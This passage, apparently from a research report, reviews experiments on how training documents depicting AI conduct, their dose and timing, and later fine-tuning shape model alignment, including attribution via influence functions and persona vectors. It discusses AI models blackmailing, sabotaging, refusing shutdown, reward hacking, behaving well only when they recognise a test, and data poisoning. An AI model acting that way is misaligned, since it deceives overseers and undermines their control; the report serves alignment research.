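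Reinforcement learning can by itself change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied it to realistic scenarios designed to teach beneficial traits and reported improvements across dozens of alignment tests. Changes on that scale could easily hide a small effect of documents used earlier in training.

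Test awareness would be the most worrying explanation, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test isn't safer. Many of the documents describe AIs being evaluated or monitored, so either set could teach a model to recognise such situations. In another post, OpenAI says that test awareness has already influenced the results of behaviour-based alignment tests. The two chat tests with substantial gains over the baseline used invented scenarios, while the test based on real ChatGPT conversations showed no substantial gain. Test awareness would explain this difference, but the emergent misalignment and safety-check tests were also artificial and showed no substantial gains.

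Researchers could measure awareness more directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of six language models. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applying such probes to OpenAI's three models would show whether the documents had made the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart. Even if they had, the models might not act on the difference, so the researchers would also need to disguise the tests and see whether the gains shrink.

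### Anthropic's evidence that gains persist

Two months after OpenAI's post, Kutasov and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result about persistence. They prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. One of them then received the generic fine-tuning, another high-quality examples of harmless conduct, and the third conversations about its values and beliefs. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. The advantage from the constitution documents lasted throughout, and the documents appeared to combine well with the later training.

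The two experiments differed in most of the ways that could affect the answer:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which various AIs choose an aligned or misaligned action | Discussions of Claude's constitution and examples of AIs following it |
| Fine-tuning | Reasoning tasks, no safety examples | Generic data with a few safety examples, or data aimed at harmlessness or values |
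| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Tasks that target harmlessness |
| Tests | Multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests | Honeypot scenarios, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment |
| Misaligned documents | Yes | No |

The training tasks may be the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct that its documents described, and even the model without the documents became better aligned during it. The result shows that an early gain in alignment can last when later training encourages the same conduct, whereas OpenAI tested whether it lasts when later training is about something else. Li and colleagues found that specification documents and later alignment fine-tuning worked far better together than either did alone, so to have an effect, the documents may have needed the safety training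 that OpenAI left out.

The documents also gave the models different reasons to apply the text to themselves. Many of Anthropic's describe Claude by name, and Anthropic trains its models to take on the Claude character. OpenAI's describe various AIs, such as a monitor called Astra in the film summary, and a model might learn how Astra behaves without applying that to itself. Even Anthropic's approach did not fully solve this problem, since its models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

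OpenAI and Anthropic both tested blackmail with versions of the same scenario, and their results agree more than the headlines suggest. Aligned documents reduced blackmail in both experiments, but in OpenAI's, misaligned documents also appear to have reduced it somewhat relative to the baseline. Some of Anthropic's lasting gain could likewise come from the topic or from extra training, since its baseline, like OpenAI's, skipped the document stage.

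A direct comparison would pair each company's documents with each kind of reinforcement learning and run the same tests on every resulting model. It should include misaligned versions of Anthropic's documents, perhaps describing a Claude that knows its constitution and ignores it.

### Later attempts to reconcile the results

No later experiment has made that comparison, but Baines and colleagues have come closest to explaining the disagreement. They cite both companies' results as part of a mixed body of evidence and test how much the effects of documents depend on later training.

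In Baines and colleagues' main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some documents describe AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, while others describe AI dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They trained a separate model on each kind of document, using about 190 million tokens for each, and then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which fairness and low cost lead to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both sets of documents shared a topic, so the conduct they depicted clearly mattered here.

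The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, but the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking the model only about its principles would not have revealed the change.

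These results suggest a way to reconcile the two companies' findings. Documents may determine a model's conduct when later training agrees with them or leaves the choice open, but lose their influence when even a little of that training conflicts with them. Anthropic's later training agreed with its documents. OpenAI's consisted mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and if some of those tasks rewarded shortcuts, they could have had the same effect as the 2% of conflicting examples. This explanation of OpenAI's result is a guess, and the experiment's invented shipping world is very different from blackmail. Most of the experiment's conditions also had only one training run.

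Reinforcement learning can weaken the effect without any openly conflicting examples. In a variant with another model, supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples left the charter-trained model 34% more likely than a control to follow the charter. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. It could recall what it had learned from the documents, but this no longer determined its choice. This supports the view that later reinforcement learning reduces the influence of documents, at least when the rewards are compatible with more than one motive.

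In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), including Korbak and Tice, offer a different reason why misaligned depictions might not do harm. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In the documents, AIs misbehave within a "quarantine" context, marked by an invented word, and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without that prompt.

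After training on a mix of such documents, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a control model. The control had the same quarantine prompts during fine-tuning but none of the documents, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the improvement. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Documents full of misbehaving AIs reduced the model's own misbehaviour, apparently because they tied the misconduct to a context that was absent from the tests. A label that recorded only whether the AI misbehaves would group these documents with ordinary stories about treacherous AIs.

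Some of the misconduct returned when prompts resembled those used in the harmful fine-tuning, even without the invented word. The method's benefit also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

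## Dose-response runs

OpenAI's researchers suspected that 340 million tokens of documents might have been too few to change how their models behaved in conversation. Comparing models trained with and without the documents can't settle this, because it tests only one amount. In a dose-response experiment, researchers train several models that differ only in how much text from one category they receive. The dose is the amount of text, and the response is the model's score on a test, such as its misalignment rate.

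A score that rises with the dose across several models is harder to attribute to chance than a difference between two models. If a category has no effect, two models will still get different scores because training runs vary, and the model that received the category will score higher about half the time. The scores of five models with five different doses can fall in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so they would rise with each increase in dose only once in 120 tries. This assumes that nothing else changes along with the dose.

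Dose-response runs also show how the effect changes with the amount of text. The text may have no effect below some threshold, in which case a filter only has to bring the amount below it. The effect may saturate, so that adding more text changes little and filtering out half of the category achieves almost nothing. It may also reverse, with a moderate amount pushing behaviour one way and a large amount pushing it back. An on/off comparison could then miss the effect entirely if it used a dose at which behaviour had returned to its baseline.

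### Designing a dose series

Every model should train on the same total number of tokens, with text from the category replacing neutral text. Otherwise the model with the highest dose also trains for longest. Which text counts as neutral depends on the question. To study the effect of depicted conduct, a researcher should replace text about AIs in neutral situations, so that every model trains on the same amount of text about AI. If the replaced text is about gardening, any effect of the topic itself will also grow with the dose.

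All the documents should go into one training stage, so that their timing stays the same as the dose changes. Four nonzero doses seem a sensible minimum, because two or three points can't trace a response that stays flat up to a threshold, then changes, then levels off. Each dose should be several times the one before, since small amounts may produce most of the effect.

Researchers also need to distinguish new documents from repeated ones. A developer can reach 100 million tokens by using that much varied text or by training on the same 10 million tokens ten times. A model may learn particular stories from repeated text, but learn what stories have in common from varied text. Training a third model on the 10 million tokens only once would help researchers interpret the result. If ten passes work no better than one, the developer needs more documents.

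### Two categories with different curves

Imagine that a developer is considering two categories of text about well-behaved AIs, short stories and news reports. In both cases the misalignment rate, in percent, follows the formula

response = 45 − 40d/(d + h),

where d is the category's percentage of training tokens. With none of the text, the rate is 45%, and no amount of it can lower the rate below 5%. The constant h is the dose that achieves half of the possible 40-point fall. Let h be 0.1 for the news reports and 0.02 for the stories.

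| Dose (% of tokens) | News reports (h = 0.1) | Stories (h = 0.02) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 41.4 | 31.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.05 | 31.7 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| 0.2 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

A developer who tested both categories only at 1%, with a margin of 3 points, would merge them, even though the stories do far better at 0.05%. The gap is widest at a dose of √(0.1 × 0.02), or about 0.045%, which lies between the two values of h. The merging rule should therefore specify a dose as well as a margin, and the dose should be one the developer might actually use.

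The curves also show how much text each category needs to produce the same effect. The stories at 0.2% do as well as the news reports at 1%, so they need a fifth as many tokens. Pharmacologists call this ratio relative potency, and here it is 5. Kutasov and colleagues found a much larger ratio, about 28, when they compared ethical advice with transcripts resembling the test.

With curves of this shape, filtering out most of a category can leave much of its effect in place. Suppose the text raises the misalignment rate instead of lowering it, and a filter removes 95% of a category that makes up 1% of the data. The remaining text, 0.05% of the data, still causes 73% of the original harm if h is 0.02, and 37% if h is 0.1. Researchers could therefore filter a harmful category thoroughly and wrongly conclude that it barely matters.

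### Early and late insertion of AI depictions

Tice and colleagues varied when their models received synthetic documents, which also changed the amount they received. One pair of models received the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, another pair only in midtraining, and a third only in a final stage of continued pretraining. The table gives misalignment rates on the Articles questions, before post-training and after it (without a system prompt). The unfiltered model, which received no synthetic documents, had rates of 45% and 35%.

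| When the documents came | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned text, before → after | Aligned text, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% → 27% | 9% → 13% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% → 45% | 6% → 24% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 74% → 46% | 1% → 15% |

Before post-training, the models that received about a tenth as much text changed more. The Textbook questions showed the same pattern, with rates of 40%, 60% and 68% for misaligned text and 6%, 4% and 1% for aligned text. The models with less text also received all of it later, so these results don't form a dose-response curve. Late documents may have more influence because less text follows them.

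The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models in the table used the same midtraining data, so they differ only in the 5 billion synthetic tokens that the "throughout" models had already read in pretraining. After post-training, the models with this early text had lower misalignment rates, by 18 points for misaligned documents and 11 points for aligned ones. The difference could come from the larger total dose, the earlier timing or, with only one run per arm, chance. Testing a model that read only half a billion synthetic tokens, spread across pretraining, would help separate the effects of dose and timing.

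The two late groups received the same amount of text, half a billion tokens, but it made up about 1% of midtraining and half of the billion-token continued pretraining stage. The stronger effect in continued pretraining could come from timing, concentration or both. After post-training, the difference between the two stages nearly disappeared for misaligned text. For aligned text, continued pretraining kept a 9-point advantage over midtraining and came close to the model trained on eleven times as much. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit from a short extra run.

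Tice and colleagues tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens, and found that the models typically reached their final misalignment rates fairly early in the stage. At a concentration of 1%, 2,000 steps contain only about 84 million synthetic tokens. They take this as some evidence that much less data would have been enough.

The learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text can change the model's parameters, fell to zero over midtraining. Later documents therefore had less influence, so a plateau would appear even if the models could have learned more. The models were also getting used to multiple-choice questions during this stage, which could change their scores in the first few thousand steps. Separate runs with 50, 150 and 500 million synthetic tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, would be a much better test of saturation.

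### Larger and smaller sets of synthetic documents

Anthropic's results suggest that adding more text continues to reduce misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs. They expect a larger set to lower it further, and when they compared sets of different sizes, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. In a separate experiment with chat transcripts, increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut the misalignment rate from about 3% to 1%.

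These comparisons come closer to a dose series, but quality may have risen along with amount. Kutasov and colleagues note that, in one comparison, the smaller datasets were not random subsets of the larger ones and had slightly different contents. They don't expect this to matter much, and they may be right. But they also found that rewriting replies could have a larger effect than tripling their number, so the difference in contents may still matter. The larger datasets also meant more training in total. Random subsets, topped up with ordinary text to a fixed length, would remove both problems.

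Baines and colleagues ran a more systematic series with their documents about AI dispatchers on trading voyages. They varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in three base models, mixing the documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Total training grew with the dose, but they also trained control models on matching amounts of unrelated text.

Changing the mix of examples in the later fine-tuning altered the models' choices more than even large changes in the number of documents. The 2% of conflicting examples that overturned the effect of 190 million tokens contained only 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). Even after training on up to a billion tokens of charter documents, a model that had seen the conflicting examples followed the charter much less often as doing so became more expensive. A developer in this position would probably gain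 more from checking the fine-tuning data than from writing another half a billion tokens of documents.

A smaller model with 4 billion parameters did not respond to 1, 5 or 50 million tokens. It might have responded to more, or it might have been unable to apply its training text. Either way, a null result at one dose in a small model is weak evidence about a larger model.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) varied the share of synthetic documents in the training mix while holding the total amount of training roughly constant. The documents were meant to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. They made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the mix (about 56,000, 11,000 or 1,500 documents), and the rest was ordinary pretraining text. The misalignment score was above the baseline in all three cases and rose slightly as the share fell.

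If the documents caused the increase, their effect must already have been close to its maximum at 1% of the mix. Otherwise, something common to all three runs, such as the extra training, probably caused it. A run on ordinary text alone would distinguish these explanations.

Results collected from existing projects can't replace a planned series of runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised 1,601 training methods for correcting failures such as hallucination and social bias. For seven of the failures, the rank correlation between the amount of training data and the score was close to zero, between −0.12 and +0.11. But the methods also differed in their training objectives, filters and settings, so, as the paper notes, the result doesn't rule out that adding data to a single method would help.

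### Toxic text and later correction

The clearest reversal in this literature comes from toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a cleaned web corpus mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, with two seeds for each mix. Keeping the amount of clean text constant avoided confusing the effect of toxic text with the loss of clean text, but higher doses again came with more training, as the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

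Without steering, the models wrote more toxic text as the toxic share of their training text rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers also tested the models with steering, which shifts their internal activity away from toxicity while they write. With steering, toxicity fell as the toxic share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the level of the model trained on clean text. On one test, weak steering lowered the toxicity score from 41 to 36 for the clean model and from 50 to 16 for the model trained on 10% toxic text.

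Preference tuning produced a similar dip. For toxic shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the scores were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. With supervised fine-tuning the dip was much smaller, from 39.3 down to 37.5 and back up to 38.2. The best toxic share depended on the kind of post-training, and a developer who tested only base models would have concluded that toxic text is only harmful.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the dip by the way a model represents concepts. They treat each concept as a direction in the model's internal activity, and define the entanglement of concept i as

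Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value near 1 means that the concept shares its direction almost completely with another one, so suppressing it will also disturb the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In the language models, simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 25% toxic text than from that of the clean model. Both findings fit the idea that exposure makes toxicity easier to isolate and suppress.

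Tice and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for the low post-trained misalignment rate of the model that read misaligned text throughout. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the toxic text was also present from the start of training, and models that received misaligned text only late did not show the same improvement. But developers can't use the 10% figure to decide how many AI depictions to keep. A model can reproduce an insult directly from a toxic post, whereas a report about a deceptive AI describes conduct that the model would have to carry out in another setting. Forum posts also differ from cleaned web text in style and subject as well as toxicity. The study is a good reason to look for a reversal after post-training, but not to expect one at any particular dose.

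### When the text arrives

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at different points. The data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. One model received it from the start, and others after 20% or 60% of training. A final model trained only on text that was already safe.

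With ordinary sampling, the base models that began receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting safety data at 0% worked best with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to a marker for unsafe content. The models had learned this marker from labels in the training text, and longer exposure may have made it more reliable.

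An earlier start also means more safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They think timing matters too, because the models with more safety data were not consistently safer. That inference is reasonable if more safety data should always help, but less convincing if the response can peak and then decline as the quantity grows, as it did with toxic text. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would remove the doubt about quantity, but models that started later would then see those tokens at a higher concentration.

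The results apply only loosely to AI depictions, because the tests measured compliance with harmful requests and the documents were not about how AIs behave. They still suggest that a developer should not choose a stage from base-model scores alone. Tice and colleagues also found that the stage that worked best before post-training was not always the best afterwards.

### Percentages and absolute counts

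A dose can be measured as a share of the training data or as an absolute number of documents, and the two can require very different amounts of text in a larger run. Suppose half a billion tokens of aligned text work well in a 50-billion-token midtraining run, or 1% of the data. To keep the same percentage in a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens, a developer would need 59 billion tokens. If the absolute amount is what matters, half a billion would still be enough, at less than 0.01% of the data.

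Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a training set, supports the absolute count. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed for an attack to work stayed nearly the same as models and datasets grew. It's doubtful that this applies to AI depictions. A planted document typically teaches a response to an unusual trigger that the rest of the data doesn't cover, whereas a story about an honest AI competes with a huge amount of other text about AIs, which grows with the dataset. Tice and colleagues list whether a fixed quantity is enough as an open question.

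Three runs could begin to show whether the number of documents or their percentage of the training text is the better measure of dose. The second run would be ten times as long as the first and include the same number of documents. The third would be as long as the second but include ten times as many documents. If the first and second runs have the same effect, the number is the better measure. If the first and third do, the percentage is. Until someone runs this test, a report of a dose should give the number, the percentage and the length of the training stage.

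### Natural text about AI

All of these series on AI depictions used synthetic documents. No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of natural text about AI in steps, although this is the text a filter would remove. Tice and colleagues tested only two amounts. The misalignment rate was 45% with all of the flagged text and 31% with none of it.

A next step is to train models with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the flagged documents removed at random. If the response is linear, the model trained on half of them should score about 38%. A score of 44% would suggest saturation, in which case only a nearly complete filter would be worth building. A score of 32% would suggest that the harm appears mainly at high doses, so even a crude filter could prevent most of it.

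That series would still measure the effect of AI as a topic. To measure the effect of the AI's conduct, the researcher would keep the amount of natural AI text constant and vary the share in which the AI misbehaves. This requires accurate labels. Suppose that 80% of the documents labelled "misaligned" are misaligned, and so are 30% of those labelled "not misaligned". A series meant to run from 0% to 100% misaligned text would then run from 30% to 80%. If the response saturates below 30%, every model in the series will get about the same score, and a category with a strong effect will appear to have none.

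## Inferring the source of a behaviour without retraining

Every experiment described so far trained at least one new model for each category or dose. A developer with thirty candidate categories can't easily do that for all of them. They could start with data attribution, which takes less compute because it uses an existing model to estimate which documents contributed to an output or would strengthen a trait. Influence functions make these estimates from the model's parameters, and persona vectors make them from its internal activations as it processes the documents.

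### Influence functions

Suppose a model has refused to be shut down, and a researcher wants to know whether a particular story z in its training text contributed. She chooses a number f to represent the behaviour, usually the log-probability of the refusal. The gradient ∇f lists how much f would rise with a tiny increase in each of the model's parameters. A second gradient, ∇L(z), lists how much the training loss on the story would rise with the same increases. Training on the story moves the parameters against ∇L(z) to lower the loss. If that movement also raises f, it makes the refusal more likely.

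The rest of the training data limits how far the parameters can move. A table of numbers called the Hessian, H, records how sharply the average loss over all the documents curves in each direction. In a sharply curved direction, the other documents hold the parameters in place and one more story barely shifts them. Multiplying by the inverse of H corrects for this:

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

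Suppose a model has only two parameters, with ∇f = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−3, 1). If the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, with no interaction between them, the influence is −[2 × (−3)/1 + 1 × 1/4] = 5.75. A positive value means that adding the story would make the refusal more likely, and a negative value means less likely. The signs reverse if f is the loss on the refusal instead of its log-probability. In a training set of 1,000 documents, adding one copy of the story would raise f by about 5.75/1,000, and removing one would lower it by about as much.

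These predictions hold only for small changes. The formula is a linear approximation around the model's current parameters, and removing a whole category could change the course of training too much for that approximation to be accurate.

### Texts behind a refusal to be shut down

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a model of that size, H would have 52 billion rows, so the paper used an approximation that treats the layers as independent. One test case was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning.

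For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was the passage about Hal that Turner's essay later cited. Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with them, asks why they can't stay, and falls silent when told to proceed with a countdown. The second-ranked text is about a man close to death in a desert. Another high-ranking text, from a separate search of documents that share words with the conversation, describes a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. Grosse and colleagues see a desire to go on living or operating as the common theme of these texts.

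A labelling scheme for AI depictions would work badly on these texts. Two of the three aren't about AI, so a filter on AI depictions wouldn't remove them. Annotators might also disagree about whether Hal misbehaves in the passage, since pleading and falling silent are less serious than sabotage.

With an 810-million-parameter model, the highest-ranked texts shared little with the conversation beyond a few words. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". If small models pick up mostly wording and larger ones pick up themes, a category could affect a large model's behaviour even if it has no effect on a small one's.

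Three texts are also a very small sample. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and found that influence was spread over many documents. They calculated influence on pretrained models, but the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, so the rankings leave out anything it learned in fine-tuning. The rankings therefore can't show how much of the refusal comes from science fiction overall.

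The researchers also found that a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. "The AI learned of the shutdown and copied itself" might therefore influence a model's response to a shutdown notice much more than "the AI copied itself after learning of the shutdown", even though annotators would give both sentences the same label.

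### Checking the rankings by retraining

A ranking of documents is a prediction that researchers can test by removing the top documents and retraining. In early work, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

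Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) had more success with emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They had a model answer 44 questions ten times each and combined the gradients using a language model's alignment ratings, so f measured misaligned behaviour in general rather than a single answer. Training Olmo 3 7B on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice led to a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each comparison, so these differences are unlikely to be chance.

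All of these examples would get the same label, "bad advice", yet their effects differed a lot. Paulo and colleagues looked for properties that might explain the differences by having a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the correlation was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

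In another test, half of the advice was good. A safety classifier called WildGuard scored 0.9998 at separating good advice from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The influence scores separated them less well, at 0.9171, but filtering by influence still worked better. In the work on text filters described at the start of this report, agreement with human judgements of quality was also a poor guide to how well a filter worked.

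Influence rankings also depend on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes correlated negatively for career and educational advice. A developer who ranks documents with a small open model may therefore remove the wrong ones for a larger model.

### Persona vectors as data scores

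At each layer, a language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for a trait such as dishonesty, a researcher collects replies that show the trait and replies that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as this difference.

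The vector can also score training data. For an example with prompt x and reply y, the researcher has the model write its own reply, y′, and calculates

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector and a stands for the activations. A high score means that the training reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply would, so fine-tuning on it should push the model towards the trait. The average score over a dataset gives a prediction for the dataset as a whole. A novel has no user prompt, but a researcher could let the model continue from the opening and compare its continuation with the real one.

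Chen and colleagues introduced this use of persona vectors in 2025. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much the model then showed the trait. But that shift is measured after training, and a developer wants to predict it from the data alone.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on the two models from Chen's project, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as insecure code or mistaken maths solutions, then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained. Persona scores did better than influence functions when the bad examples resembled the test, as with medical advice. They were less reliable when the bad examples were very different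 from the test, and a simpler version that omits y′ sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. Influence functions calculated for a persona vector, rather than for a particular answer, gave the best results across the datasets.

Persona scores take 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 for influence functions. But a story about a ship's AI is very different from a test in which a model writes code, so AI depictions probably fall into the less reliable case.

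Two categories can also have similar persona scores but different effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts about current events. The instructions for one version of the data were to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. The instructions for the other described a world in which the claim was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers think this is because the model came to believe the claim instead of asserting something it still represented as false. Persona vectors detected falsehoods in both versions but gave them similar scores on every trait. A developer relying on those scores would have merged two categories that needed separate labels.

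The opposite error is also possible. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open models for directions that produce misaligned answers when strengthened. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these directions. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

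Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for each direction strengthened that direction in 21 of 23 cases. But it did not reliably make the models misaligned, even when the researchers reformatted selected documents as replies to a user. The highest misalignment rate from these documents was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Invented questions and answers based on the same documents produced more misalignment, reaching 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 4.0% for ones based on random documents, so the subject matter contributed something. But high-scoring villainous text had little effect in its original form. The models had already learned to act as assistants, so the same documents may have a different effect in pretraining.

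### Comparing scores with labels

Despite these problems, a developer can use either kind of score to check a labelling scheme before paying for training runs. If the labels track what affects the model's behaviour, scores should be similar within each label and differ between labels.

Consider eight invented documents about AI, scored by their influence on a deceptive answer:

| Document | Conduct | Genre | Score |
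|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misaligned | Fiction | 9 |
| B | Misaligned | Fiction | 7 |
| C | Misaligned | News | 8 |
| D | Misaligned | News | 0 |
| E | Aligned | Fiction | 8 |
| F | Aligned | Fiction | 6 |
| G | Aligned | News | 2 |
| H | Aligned | News | 0 |

The average score is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 98, which is the total variation. The misaligned documents average 6 and the aligned ones 4, so each group's average is 1 away from the overall average. The variation between the groups is 8 × 1² = 8, or 8% of the total, and the other 92% is within the groups. For genre, the averages are 7.5 and 2.5, so the variation between groups is 8 × 2.5² = 50, or 51% of the total.

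With eight documents in two groups of four, random labels would account for a seventh of the variation on average, and conduct accounts for less than that. Genre accounts for much more, but 4 of the 35 possible ways to split these documents into two equal groups account for at least as much as genre does. A real test would need hundreds of documents or more, which is feasible because scoring them requires no training.

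Next, the developer can set the labels aside and group the documents by score. The widest gap is between 2 and 6, which puts A, B, C, E and F in a high group and D, G and H in a low one. Genre matches this grouping for seven of the eight documents, and conduct for only five. The one document that genre doesn't match is C, a news report with a high score. On reading C, the developer might find that it includes the AI's own explanation of its lie, and that the four stories also give the AI's reasons while the other reports don't. "Reasons narrated" would then fit the scores better than either label, but the developer would need to check it on new documents, as with any redrawn category.

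Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, grouped real data in a similar way. They compared the activations for test prompts with those for examples from OLMo 2's preference tuning, then clustered the similarities. This method used no labels and revealed a harmful behaviour they call distractor-triggered compliance. They retrained on modified data to check that the examples they had identified were responsible for the behaviour.

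The groups depend on which score the researcher uses. In one test, Kowal and colleagues looked for the source of an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while influence on an "evil" persona vector pointed to examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. The two methods can support different labelling schemes, so a scheme that fits both scores would be more convincing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) likewise argues that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view.

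A category of documents can have a substantial effect even if its label accounts for little of the variation in scores. If misaligned documents had an average score of 6 and aligned ones 4 across a large corpus, replacing 1,000 misaligned documents with 1,000 aligned ones would lower the total score by about 2,000, however much individual documents varied. The developer should compare averages to estimate a category's effect, and use the share of variation to judge whether a different label might identify the influential documents more efficiently.

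Adding up scores also ignores saturation. If a hundred stories are enough to teach a model a pattern and the training text contains a thousand, removing any one of them would have little effect, even though removing all of them would change the model. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't reveal interactions between examples.

As a final check, the developer can retrain the model on high-scoring, low-scoring and random sets of documents, each with the same number of tokens, and compare the results with those from a split by label. If the split by score changes the model's behaviour and the split by label doesn't, the labelling scheme leaves out something important.

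### Science fiction and Claude's misconduct

Attribution matters in practice because developers already draw conclusions about where their models' behaviour comes from. Kutasov and colleagues inferred from Claude's behaviour that its expectations of AIs came from science fiction, without first ranking any training documents.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail and sabotage in their tests. Safety training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, the conduct might have spread from other parts of post-training, or safety training might have left gaps that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the tools that the model had in these tests. Alignment also improved during later reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model, which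 would be surprising if that training were the source of the problem.

This is a reasonable case for pretraining as the source, but pretraining data includes much more than science fiction. The evidence for science fiction in particular is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a sabotage scenario had another name, and that training on stories about good AIs reduced misconduct.

The name change fits other sources equally well, such as news reports or safety papers. Misconduct was still quite common under the name Claude, so losing the safety-trained Claude character can't be the whole explanation.

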